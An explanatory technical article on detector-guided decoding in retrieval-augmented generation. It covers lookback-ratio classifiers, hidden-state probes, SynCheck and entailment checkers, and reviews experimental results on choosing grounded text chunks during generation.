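# Using a model's internal signals to choose grounded text while it answers from retrieved documents

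## What it means to guide generation with a detector

Detector-guided decoding is a family of methods for keeping a language model's answers grounded in its source documents. Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's predictions into text. During decoding, a second function, the detector, scores each new stretch of text for how likely the documents are to support it. Depending on the score, the system keeps the text, replaces it or withholds it from the user. Some detectors are separate models that take the text as input. Others use internal signals, such as attention weights and hidden states, which the model already computes when it generates text.

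### How a model writes, and what retrieval adds

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The decoder picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

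P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The standard rules for picking a token, surveyed in *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), use only these probabilities. Greedy search always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so repeated runs from the same point can give different continuations. Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and returns the most probable one. Greedy search and sampling never remove a token once they have added it.

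A model acquires most of its knowledge in training and stores it in its parameters. Retrieval-augmented generation also gives the model text from outside documents. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, searched for those closest to the question, and joined them to the question before the generator wrote its answer. The retrieved text in the prompt is called the context. The model still uses its stored knowledge when it has this context. On one set of questions, the system answered correctly in 11.8 percent of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues considered this a strength, but it makes answers harder to trace to a source.

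A language model uses the same network to draw on what it learned in training and on the retrieved passage. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. For each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which holds what the network has worked out so far at that position. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state. Each layer also contains attention heads, which let one position draw on others. Each head divides a total weight of one among the tokens so far and mixes in information from them in proportion to their weights. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, has 32 layers and 1,024 heads in all. The weight that a head puts on the retrieved passage indicates how much it is drawing on the passage at that moment, but not whether it drew the right fact.

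### Grounded and true

A statement is grounded if the context supports it, whether or not it is true. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, illustrates the difference with the case of a former office-holder. Suppose a user asks who the harbour commissioner is, and the retrieved passage is an old article that names Lopes, whom Adeyemi has since replaced. The answer "Lopes" is grounded but false, while "Adeyemi", which the model may have learned in training, is true but ungrounded. If the user asks instead who held the post according to the article, "Lopes" is both grounded and true.

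A grounding detector will score "Lopes" higher either way, so a decoder that follows it passes the documents' errors on to the reader. When *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 only wrong passages, both models dropped correct knowledge of their own in about 56 percent of cases. No grounding score would catch those answers, because the passages support them. The case for still preferring grounded text is that a reader can check it. As *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out, a true answer from memory leaves the reader nothing to verify it against. Answering from memory also produces false answers whenever the memory is wrong.

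### Why a model can pass over a correct passage

A model can fail to use a correct passage even when it has one, which limits how much retrieval helps. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu et al., 2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on summarising news articles and answering questions from documents that contained the facts. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated 49.6 percent of the summaries and 67.8 percent of the answers correct.

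One reason a model's answer can contradict a retrieved document is that the model relies on what it memorized in training. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave the first LLaMA model a passage stating that Argentina had won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many times Argentina had won. The model answered "Two", which was correct until the 2022 win.

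Whether a model answers from memory or from the retrieved passage depends on more than the passage. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with prompts that made a false claim, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the correct fact. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often (a rank correlation of 0.53 with size). Rewording the question changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in one model, Qwen3-14B. Replacing the bare claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised reliance on the prompt in all 31 models. Because the claims were false, these figures give little evidence of how often a model errs when given a good document, but they suggest that reliance on the context is not a fixed trait of a model. It also doesn't seem to have a fixed location inside a model. *Cutting Off the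 Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified separate "memory heads" and "context heads" in GPT-2 XL, but Fouilhé and colleagues cite later experiments in which heads switched roles when the conflict changed slightly.

A model can also cite the right page but misread it. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long visual documents, compares answers from retrieved pages with answers from the needed pages alone. Even when retrieval had found every needed page, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26 and 20 points lower with the retrieved pages, and in 87 percent of these errors the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost 1.9 to 4.2 points, so the gap is now small for the strongest recent models.

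Staying grounded is harder when the retrieved material answers only part of a question. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a small pilot study, Mohammadi (2026) wrote 30 cases around three-part questions, with material that often covered only some of the parts. Without an explicit instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B filled most of the gaps from their own knowledge, with unsupported-claim rates of 0.71 and 0.90 respectively. Some failures were subtler, such as an answer that turned a statement that many job sites prohibit bots into a flat "no".

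Support from the source can also weaken as a response gets longer. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured support on a scale from 0 to 1 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia texts. Average support fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. As the summary grew, attention moved towards the model's own earlier text. Mistral-7B showed little of either change. The link between the two is a correlation across four models, but it fits the idea behind the lookback ratio, which measures how a head divides its attention between the context and the text already written.

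Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues proposed, is one remedy that needs no detector. It runs the model with and without the context at every step and picks the next token from softmax[(1 + α) · z_with − α · z_without]. Here z stands for the model's raw token scores, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and a larger α gives more weight to tokens that the context made more likely. The method pushes every token towards the passage without judging individual tokens. Huang notes that if the passage contains a wrong date, this can make the answer more faithful to the passage but less true.

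### Acting while the model writes

A detector can also run after the answer is complete. If the system then attaches a warning, the user still has a bad answer. Regenerating the whole answer discards the correct parts and may repeat the mistake.

Waiting can also lead to more errors, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9677 is prime. The models answered "Yes" or "No" in the first token over 95 percent of the time, and when that answer was wrong, they went on to justify it. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. When asked about such false claims separately, GPT-4 identified 87 percent of them as wrong and ChatGPT 67 percent. The errors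 came from continuing consistently with a wrong first token, not from missing knowledge.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how much one fabricated claim raises the chance that the next is also fabricated, using open-ended answers from the Qwen3 models without retrieved documents. The chance rose by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Hard topics could explain part of this, but the effect remained among answers that mixed sound and fabricated claims. Chakrabarti then adjusted the token probabilities during writing, using a stronger model as reference, and cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 percent across six models. This is good evidence that correcting an answer midway prevents later errors, but weaker evidence for detectors that read only the model's own signals, because the correction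 relied on a stronger model. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) found a loosely similar result in chains of models that pass text to one another. Running the same checks between steps instead of at the end lowered the share of errors that remained by 42.2 percentage points.

Guided decoding therefore runs as a loop. The model generates a short run of text, often a chunk of eight tokens and sometimes a sentence. The detector scores it. The decoder then decides what to do, and it has three actions to pick from:

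- **Choose among candidates.** The model samples several continuations of the same text, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest score.
- **Go back and regenerate.** The decoder deletes recent text and resumes from an earlier point, a move known as backtracking.
- **Stop.** The decoder ends the answer early, or withholds it and tells the user that the documents do not settle the question.

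In the harbour commissioner example, the answer so far reads "The commissioner is". One candidate continues with Lopes and the article's date, another with Adeyemi, and a third with a name from some other port. A good grounding detector ranks the first highest, and the loop moves on to the next chunk. If the third name were already in the text, choosing among continuations would do little good, because all of them would be about the wrong person. Huang makes this point about backtracking, which can change the person by undoing earlier text, whereas adjusting what follows may only produce a fluent sentence about the wrong one. If the article names no commissioner, every candidate is ungrounded and the highest score marks only the least bad one, which is a reason to stop instead of choosing one.

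Guiding generation with a detector depends on how well the detector separates grounded text from ungrounded text. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the detector scores a random grounded item above a random ungrounded one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ordering. The attention-based detector of Chuang and colleagues reached 0.66 on eight-token chunks from a type of task outside its training, so it ordered about two in three such pairs correctly. AUROC is an incomplete measure for decoding because it pools items from many answers, whereas a decoder compares candidates for one place in one answer, and those may differ by only a few words. It also measures only ordering, so it doesn't provide a score at which the decoder should stop.

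### Origins in controlled generation

Researchers first used separate classifiers to steer trained models toward a chosen style or topic. *Plug and Play Language Models*, or PPLM (Dathathri, Madotto et al., 2019), scored text with a small sentiment classifier or a list of topic words, and at each token shifted GPT-2's internal activations in the direction that raised the score. The same score could be used to pick the best of several samples. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) adjusted the model's token probabilities instead of its activations. It multiplied the probability of each likely next token by a classifier's estimate that the completed text would have the wanted property, such as formality, if that token came next.

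Work on summarisation made grounding the target. In 2019, Falke and colleagues reranked summaries with entailment models, which predict whether one text supports another, but this put 3 percent more unfaithful summaries in first place. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a weighted mix of faithfulness metrics instead. On short news summaries, human raters found 49.5 percent of the reranked outputs free of factual error, against 43.5 percent for plain beam search. Scoring during generation raised this to 56.5 percent, but the metrics worked poorly on fragments, so the system had to draft the rest of the summary before it could score the next token.

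Internal signals made it possible to score the fragment itself, and Chuang and colleagues built their 2024 detector on attention weights alone. They could not use FUDGE's token-by-token reweighting because the model computes its attention before the decoder picks a token. All the possible next tokens therefore share one attention pattern, and the detector cannot tell two candidates apart until each is several tokens long.

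## Choosing a score that works on unfinished text

In guided decoding, the detector has to score fragments rather than finished answers, and a fragment may break off before it makes any claim. For example, "The commissioner, who took" is neither grounded nor ungrounded yet. Such fragments are hard for an entailment checker to score because it judges statements. Chuang and colleagues tested one trained on about 731,000 labelled examples. Its AUROC was 0.766 on summary passages that were either wholly grounded or wholly ungrounded, but 0.571 on eight-token windows.

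The score also has to be quick to compute, because generation waits for it. Small classifiers on internal signals are fast. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) timed several probes at 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for generating the answer. *COMPASS* (2025), which runs an attention-based risk classifier during decoding, saves time by reading the attention only once every few tokens.

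A less obvious difficulty is that the detector helps choose the text it later scores. Chuang and colleagues trained their detector on greedy answers, then used it on sampled candidates that continued text it had already picked. Selection removes the errors the detector catches and leaves the ones it misses, so its accuracy on ordinary answers probably overstates its accuracy when it guides generation. Internal signals can also shift as a response gets longer. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the first two steps of a model's reasoning about images, and its AUROC fell by around 10 points on later steps. Their 7-billion-parameter model worked from images, not retrieved text, but a detector trained only on the openings of answers could also become less accurate later in long ones.

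### The lookback ratio

Chuang and colleagues compute the lookback ratio as follows. Suppose the context has N tokens and the model is about to write token t of its answer, so that t − 1 answer tokens already exist. For each attention head, the detector takes two averages and combines them:

A(context) = total attention on the context ÷ N

A(new) = total attention on the answer so far ÷ (t − 1)

lookback ratio = A(context) ÷ [A(context) + A(new)]

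Because these are averages per token, a head that spreads its attention evenly over everything has a ratio of 0.5 however long the answer is. Its total attention on the passage would fall as the answer grew. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) used this total in *AggTruth* and suggested adding the passage's share of the input as an extra feature to correct for the fall.

Suppose the context has 100 tokens and the answer so far has 10. Head A puts 0.96 of its attention on the context and 0.04 on the answer, which averages 0.0096 per context token and 0.004 per answer token. Dividing the context average by the sum of the two averages gives a ratio of 0.71. Head B puts 0.80 on the context and 0.20 on the answer, so its averages are 0.008 and 0.02 and its ratio is 0.29. Head B still gives most of its attention to the context, but its ratio is lower because the average answer token gets more attention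 than the average context token.

The detector averages each head's ratio over all the steps in a chunk. A logistic classifier then turns the averages into a probability that the chunk is grounded:

P(grounded) = σ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r₁ is the first head's average ratio and w₁ is its weight. The classifier learns the weights and the constant b from labelled examples. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it has 1,024 weights, one for each head. Suppose there were only two heads, A and B, with weights of 4 and −2, and b were −1.2. A candidate chunk with average ratios of 0.70 and 0.30 would get σ(2.8 − 0.6 − 1.2) = σ(1.0) = 0.73. Another candidate, with ratios of 0.40 and 0.50, would get σ(−0.6) = 0.35, so the decoder would keep the first.

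The negative weight in this example is realistic. For some heads, more attention to the context is associated with ungrounded text, and Chuang and colleagues suspect that these heads keep an answer consistent with itself. The classifier needs heads with negative weights as well as heads with positive ones. After training on question answering, it scored 0.853 on summaries with all heads and 0.828 with the 100 heads of largest weight, positive or negative, but 0.754 with the 100 most positive ones. The classifier therefore has to learn which heads matter and whether more attention to the context from each one suggests grounded or ungrounded text.

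All candidates for the next token share the same attention pattern, so this score cannot rank them. After "The commissioner is", "Lopes" and "Adeyemi" would score the same, because the choice between them doesn't affect attention until the following step.

The same delay weakens the score for a whole chunk. In an eight-token chunk, the first of the eight sets of ratios is the same for every candidate, and the last token affects none of the sets. The score therefore does not reflect a wrong name in the last position until the next chunk. Matys and colleagues propose describing each token by the attention map of the step after it. That would fix the alignment, but the decoder would have to run one more step for every candidate, including those it discards.

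### From clean spans to eight-token windows

To train the classifier, Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the ungrounded spans in answers that Llama-2-7B-Chat had written. They then divided the text into training examples in two ways. In the easier version, each example was a whole span, either entirely grounded or entirely ungrounded. Span boundaries aren't known during decoding, so the second version used every possible window of eight tokens and counted a window as ungrounded if it overlapped a marked span at all.

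This rule produces many mixed examples. Itkin (2026) measured the ungrounded spans in RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 responses from six models with unsupported passages marked by hand, in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*. The median span was five tokens, counting each word as one token. A five-token span in the middle of an answer overlaps twelve eight-token windows. Four of them contain the whole span, while the first and last contain one ungrounded token and seven grounded ones. All twelve get the same label, although the classifier uses averages in which the grounded tokens may dominate.

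The table gives the AUROC for both versions. "Own task" means held-out examples of the task the detector was trained on, and "other task" means the task it was not trained on. The entailment checker was trained separately beforehand, so its scores appear under "other task".

| Detector | Learned from | Other task | Clean spans: own task | Clean spans: other task | Windows: own task | Windows: other task |
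|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback classifier | Summaries | Questions | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Lookback classifier | Questions | Summaries | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Summaries | Questions | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Questions | Summaries | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Entailment checker | Separate data | Summaries | – | 0.766 | – | 0.571 |
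| Entailment checker | Separate data | Questions | – | 0.586 | – | 0.618 |

The lookback classifier and the hidden-state probe are about equally good on clean spans, and both carry over well to a new task. But on windows, the probe trained on summaries scores 0.952 on other summaries and 0.588 on questions, which is close to guessing. The lookback classifier, also trained on summaries, scores 0.853 and 0.660. Testing only on summaries would have favored the probe, yet using it to guide decoding did not improve summaries from a different news source.

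The probe's score on its own task unexpectedly rose from 0.833 to 0.952 when the examples became harder. One possible reason is that neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens. If windows from the same answer appear in both the training and test data, a probe with 4,096 inputs can score well by recognising which answer a window came from.

Matys and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, also with eight-token windows. Their results are better evidence that the probe transfers poorly to new data than that the lookback classifier transfers well. After training on one set of news summaries, the layer-28 probe scored 0.981 on held-out parts of that set but only 0.691 on a second set of news summaries. The retrained lookback classifier fell from 0.882 to 0.700. On two sets of questions, it scored about 0.52, while the probe scored 0.70 and 0.61. The lookback classifier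 led by more than 0.01 only when both were trained on questions and tested on summaries, where it scored 0.64 and 0.68 against the probe's 0.60 and 0.62.

Their own detector, which uses only the attention on the retrieved passage, did better than both in all four tests, scoring 0.66 to 0.72. They point out that the lookback ratio counts the whole prompt as context, including the instructions and the question, which change from task to task. Measuring attention on the passage itself therefore seems wise, although even the top score of 0.72 is well short of a reliable ordering.

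### Combining several signals

A decoder can avoid scoring fragments by waiting for the end of each sentence. *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes SynCheck, a detector that does this. For each new sentence, SynCheck collects up to ten numbers in four groups, and a small neural network combines them into one score.

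**Likelihood** is the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. SynCheck records the lowest and average token probabilities in the sentence. A low value suggests that neither the passage nor the model's memory supplied the fact. Likelihood is weak evidence on its own, since a baseline that used only the lowest probability had an average AUROC of about 0.62. One reason may be that a model's uncertainty is often high only at the start of an error. Itkin cites earlier work in which the spread of the token probabilities detected the first token of an ungrounded span with an AUROC near 0.8, but did little better than chance on the tokens after it.

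**Uncertainty** covers that spread. SynCheck measures it as entropy, −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, and takes the average and maximum for the sentence. The group also includes local intrinsic dimension, which estimates the number of independent directions in which the hidden states around a given one vary. SynCheck computes it in layers 15 to 17 from the distances between the sentence's last hidden state and those of stored examples. Wu and colleagues left this measure out for summaries and for text written from structured data, where it had not helped.

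**Influence of the context** compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the retrieved passage, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_with log(p_with ÷ p_without), which is zero when the passage makes no difference. SynCheck averages this divergence over the sentence and counts the positions where it exceeds 3. This needs a second run of the model, in parallel with the first. If the model has already memorised the right answer, removing the passage changes little, so a grounded answer looks ungrounded. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) encountered this problem on factual questions.

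**Semantic alignment** is meant to catch sentences where the model relied on the passage and was confident, but got its meaning wrong. The other three groups of signals can all look normal in that case, so SynCheck runs AlignScore, a separate model that checks whether the passage entails the new sentence.

Wu and colleagues tested SynCheck on question answering, summaries, business descriptions written from structured records, and three sets of biographies. Its average AUROC was 0.831 for text by Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.867 for Mistral 7B Instruct. AlignScore alone averaged 0.799 and 0.844, and removing it from SynCheck hurt performance more than removing any other feature. Because SynCheck combines internal signals with this external checker, which is its strongest part, its results show little about how well internal signals would work alone.

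The other signals also help. Removing the signal that measures the context's influence lowered SynCheck's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03. Most of SynCheck's gain over AlignScore came from the business descriptions, where AlignScore had trouble with details such as ratings and locations. The AUROC there rose from 0.679 to 0.785 for Llama and from 0.731 to 0.856 for Mistral. On one of the biography sets, AlignScore alone did better than SynCheck for both models. SynCheck's average AUROCs aren't comparable with the lookback classifier's 0.66, because SynCheck scores complete sentences and, for three of the six tasks, was trained on examples of the same task.

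### Reading the text with a second model

Attention weights and hidden states are available only to someone who can run the model, which rules out closed models such as GPT-4. One workaround is to pass the context and the answer to a second, open model and measure its signals instead. Wu and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B Chat as the second model. SynCheck's average AUROC was 0.821 on text by Llama 2 13B, 0.805 on text by Llama 2 70B and 0.855 on text by Mistral, so it made little difference whether the signals came from the model that wrote the text. AlignScore probably helped, because it doesn't use that model's signals.

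O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, dropped the external checker. They gave a Gemma 2 model, the observer, a source text followed by a sentence, and trained a linear probe on its hidden state at the sentence's full stop. The probe's F1, which is high only if it flags most of the ungrounded sentences and few others, was 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries. On short stories that end with a logical contradiction, such as a bald character going for a haircut, the probe's F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.48 for lookback ratios taken from the observer.

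The news scores are probably too high. A GPT-4.1 model wrote the ungrounded sentences under instructions to invent a detail, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may detect traces of that process. Chuang and colleagues avoided an existing dataset of this kind because a classifier could learn to detect who wrote a sentence instead of whether the source supports it.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used errors that models had made without being told to. They trained on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth and tested on 2,700 others by six models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. With observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894. When they asked the same observers directly whether the response contained anything unsupported, the AUROC was 0.418 to 0.728. They tried only one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap, but the hidden states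 clearly contained information that the observers' answers did not.

Part of the 0.894 comes from telling weak models from strong ones, because the share of responses with an ungrounded passage ranged from 9.3 percent for GPT-4 to 55.8 percent for Mistral. When each model's responses were scored separately, the best observer averaged 0.857 across models and scored 0.811 on GPT-4. These figures are more relevant to decoding, since a decoder compares candidates from one model. But they were measured on complete responses, and a probe that averages hidden states over a whole response may do much worse on eight tokens. An observer is also slower than a probe on the model's own states. Reading one response took 60 to 198 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and a decoder would need the observer to read every candidate.

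### Making the choices in order

The first step is to choose a signal, and the options depend on access to the model and on speed. With an open model, attention and hidden states can be read with almost no overhead. A newer option is a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a small number of active features. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports AUROCs above 0.80 with this method on RAGTruth for two Llama 2 models. With a closed model, the signal has to come from an observer or an entailment checker. Rathmayr and colleagues found that an observer's middle layers worked better than its last one, and that averaging over the response's tokens beat reading a single position by at least 0.07. The running system must also match the training set-up. When they accidentally loaded an observer at a different numerical precision,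 the AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16.

The choice of signal limits which units of text can be scored. Entailment checkers need a sentence, while attention can be scored over a chunk. A shorter unit catches errors earlier, which matters because errors persist. In RAGTruth, Itkin found that a word had a 90.2 percent chance of being ungrounded if the word before it was, and a 0.6 percent chance if it was not. A longer unit gives a steadier score. Itkin also found that surrounding text improves detection. With lookback ratios from a Qwen3-14B reader, a classifier that scored each piece separately had an AUROC of 0.73, while a recurrent network that processed them as a sequence reached 0.838. That network runs in both directions, so a decoder cannot use it as it stands, but a left-to-right version could still use earlier chunks.

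Labels should match the unit of text being scored and come from the kind of text the model will produce. Chuang and colleagues needed only 1,000 summaries, which cost about $12 to label with GPT-4o. People agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers. Those checks covered whether a response was correct overall, but a window's label depends on exactly where GPT-4o marked the start and end of a span. The training data should include both sampled and greedy text, as well as the later parts of long answers.

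Testing on a held-out domain is then essential, because held-out examples from the same dataset can give a score as misleading as the probe's 0.981. The test set should come from another source and, if the system will handle several tasks, from another task. Even a probe trained on a task can do poorly on that task in a different dataset. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes on both summaries and questions, but on a second benchmark the probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on questions and only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries.

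The last step is to set a threshold, which a decoder needs if it goes back or stops, but not if it only picks the best of several candidates. The right value depends on how common ungrounded text is. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of ungrounded passages and 20 percent of grounded ones. About two in three flags are correct if 35 percent of passages are ungrounded, but fewer than one in three are correct if only 10 percent are ungrounded. Rathmayr and colleagues saw this effect at a fixed threshold of 0.5, where their best probe's F1 was 0.763 over all six models but about 0.40 on the two that made the fewest errors. Guided decoding makes ungrounded text rarer, so the threshold should be set using text from the guided decoder rather than ordinary answers.

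## Choosing among sampled chunks

The simplest detector-guided decoder only chooses among candidates and never revises what it has written. Chuang and colleagues built such a decoder around their lookback classifier and named it Lookback Lens Guided Decoding. It repeats five steps:

1. Give the model the instructions, the context and the answer so far.
2. Sample k chunks independently from that point. In the main experiment k is eight, and each chunk has eight tokens.
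3. For each chunk, average every head's lookback ratio over the steps in the chunk. For Llama-2-7B-Chat this gives a list of 1,024 averages, v̄ⱼ for chunk j.
4. Run the classifier F on each list and find the highest score: C* = argmaxⱼ F(v̄ⱼ).
5. Append C* to the answer, discard the other chunks and return to the first step, until the model ends its answer or reaches the maximum length.

Selection only helps if the candidates differ, so the sampling has to be fairly random. Chuang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9, which stays close to the model's own probabilities, and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together account for 95 percent of the probability. These probabilities affect which chunks are sampled, but the decoder then chooses among them by score alone, so an unlikely chunk with a high score beats a likely one with a lower score.

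### One step, with numbers

Suppose the context is a port's annual report, which lists last year's cargo as 4.1 million tonnes, up from 3.9 million. The answer so far is "Last year the port handled", and the model samples three chunks. The scores below come from the previous section's two-head classifier, σ(4r₁ − 2r₂ − 1.2), with invented ratios.

| Candidate | r₁ | r₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
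| "4.1 million tonnes of cargo" | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| "9.3 million tonnes of cargo" | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| "more cargo than the year before" | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The figure of 9.3 million does not appear in the report, and the chunk containing it gets the lowest score. The decoder appends "4.1 million tonnes of cargo", discards the other two chunks and samples again from the longer text. Only the order of the scores matters, so the decoder would have made the same choice if they had been 0.12, 0.05 and 0.09. The vague candidate is also grounded, and the score gives no credit for the more useful candidate's specific figure, so slightly different ratios would have put the vague one first.

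Real scores can be less consistent than these. *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Chuang, 2026) reports scores for an example based on a news article about Beyoncé's earnings. Greedy decoding produced the claim that she had earned an estimated $100 million, a figure that is not in the article. In the guided run, an early candidate that put her earnings at $30 million, apparently also without support, scored 0.65, while one about the biggest year of her career scored 0.99 and was chosen. Later, a candidate with the $100 million figure scored only 0.05, and one about her endorsement deals was chosen with a score of 0.94. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 would have accepted the $30 million candidate, but ranking rejected both unsupported figures because each pool contained a higher-scoring candidate.

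### The 2024 experiment

Chuang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a classifier trained only on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They used three sets of prompts:

- **XSum** asks for short summaries of BBC articles. GPT-4o judged whether each of 1,000 summaries was fully supported.
- **Natural Questions** consists of questions that people typed into Google. The prompt held three documents, with the answer in the middle one, and a response counted as right if it contained an accepted answer.
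- **MT-Bench** is a set of two-turn conversations. GPT-3.5 supplied the first reply and Llama the second. GPT-4o rated how faithful the second reply was to the conversation, on a scale of 1 to 10 and over 50 questions, and GPT-4 rated overall quality separately.

Chuang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with other detectors choosing among the chunks. The hidden-state probes and the small entailment model were trained on GPT-4o labels they had collected for this work. The large entailment model is the one trained on about 731,000 examples.

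| Detector choosing the chunks | XSum, % correct | Natural Questions, % correct | MT-Bench, faithfulness | MT-Bench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 49.0 | 71.2 | 6.08 | 5.10 |
| Lookback classifier | 58.6 | 74.2 | 6.27 | 5.10 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 47.5 | 73.9 | 5.65 | 5.16 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 48.9 | 73.0 | 5.71 | 5.06 |
| Hidden states, layer 32 | 48.3 | 73.9 | 5.49 | 4.91 |
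| Small entailment model | 44.1 | 72.5 | 5.72 | 4.99 |
| Large entailment model | 59.0 | 74.2 | 6.12 | 5.03 |

On XSum, the lookback classifier cut the number of ungrounded summaries from 510 to 414 in 1,000, a relative reduction of 18.8 percent. All the figures come from single runs, but if the two sets of verdicts are independent, the 9.6-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. The large entailment model did equally well, since a gap of 0.4 points is too small to distinguish from chance at this sample size. With either detector, about four summaries in ten still contained something the article did not support.

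Chuang and colleagues report no run in which the decoder picks one of the eight chunks at random, so the table does not separate the effect of the detector from the effect of sampling instead of decoding greedily. For XSum, the hidden-state probes provide a rough substitute. They chose from pools sampled in the same way and did about as well as greedy decoding, which suggests that the gain came from the lookback score and not from sampling. GPT-4o both labelled the classifier's training data and judged the summaries, so the classifier could have learned patterns particular to GPT-4o's judgments. But the probes learned from the same labels and gained nothing, which makes that explanation less likely.

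The result on Natural Questions is weaker. Every detector in the table raised the score, by 1.3 to 3.0 points, including those that failed on XSum, so some of the lookback classifier's 3.0 points may come from sampling. The measure also misses some errors, because a response can contain the accepted answer and still add something unsupported. An accepted answer appeared in 71.2 percent of the greedy responses, but GPT-4o rated only 67.8 percent of the greedy responses correct.

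The rise of 0.19 on MT-Bench comes from only 50 questions, too few to give it much weight. Overall quality stayed at 5.10, which is mildly reassuring. Choosing chunks with the hidden-state probes or the small entailment model lowered faithfulness by 0.36 to 0.59, so using a poor detector may be worse than using none.

### Why the best-looking probe did not help

The hidden-state probes had looked like by far the best detectors on eight-token windows from the task they were trained on. Chuang and colleagues did not directly test why the probes failed on XSum, but they suggest that the cause was probably distribution shift, meaning that the text scored during decoding differed from the training text.

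The probes were trained on greedy summaries of one set of articles and then scored sampled text about another, so they did face a shift in data. The same was true of the lookback classifier. When Matys and colleagues trained both kinds of detector on one set of news summaries and tested them on another, the two were almost equally accurate. If accuracy on new text were the whole explanation, we would expect them to guide decoding about equally well, but on XSum they were about ten points apart.

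Another possible reason is that the probes may have scored well partly by recognising which answer a window came from. This would not help during decoding, when all eight candidates at a given point continue the same answer to the same prompt. Their scores would rise or fall together, leaving their order to noise. An AUROC that pools windows from many answers would not reveal this problem.

The large entailment model's results are another reason to doubt that pooled AUROC predicts how well a detector will guide decoding. Its AUROC on windows from summaries was only 0.571, about the same as that of the hidden-state probes trained on questions (0.561 to 0.583), yet the model raised XSum to 59.0 percent. Before putting a detector into a decoder, it would be better to label several candidates for the same place in the same answer and measure how often the detector ranks a grounded candidate above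 an ungrounded one.

### Entailment models and unfinished sentences

The small entailment model lowered the XSum score by 4.9 points. Its AUROC on windows from summaries was 0.530, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Part of the problem may be that entailment models are normally trained on whole sentences. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a one-billion-parameter checker, one trained on complete summaries and one trained further on text cut off at arbitrary points. In the first third of a sentence, the ordinary version had an F1 of 4.9 for catching unsupported text, while the version trained on fragments had 27.0, which is far better but still low.

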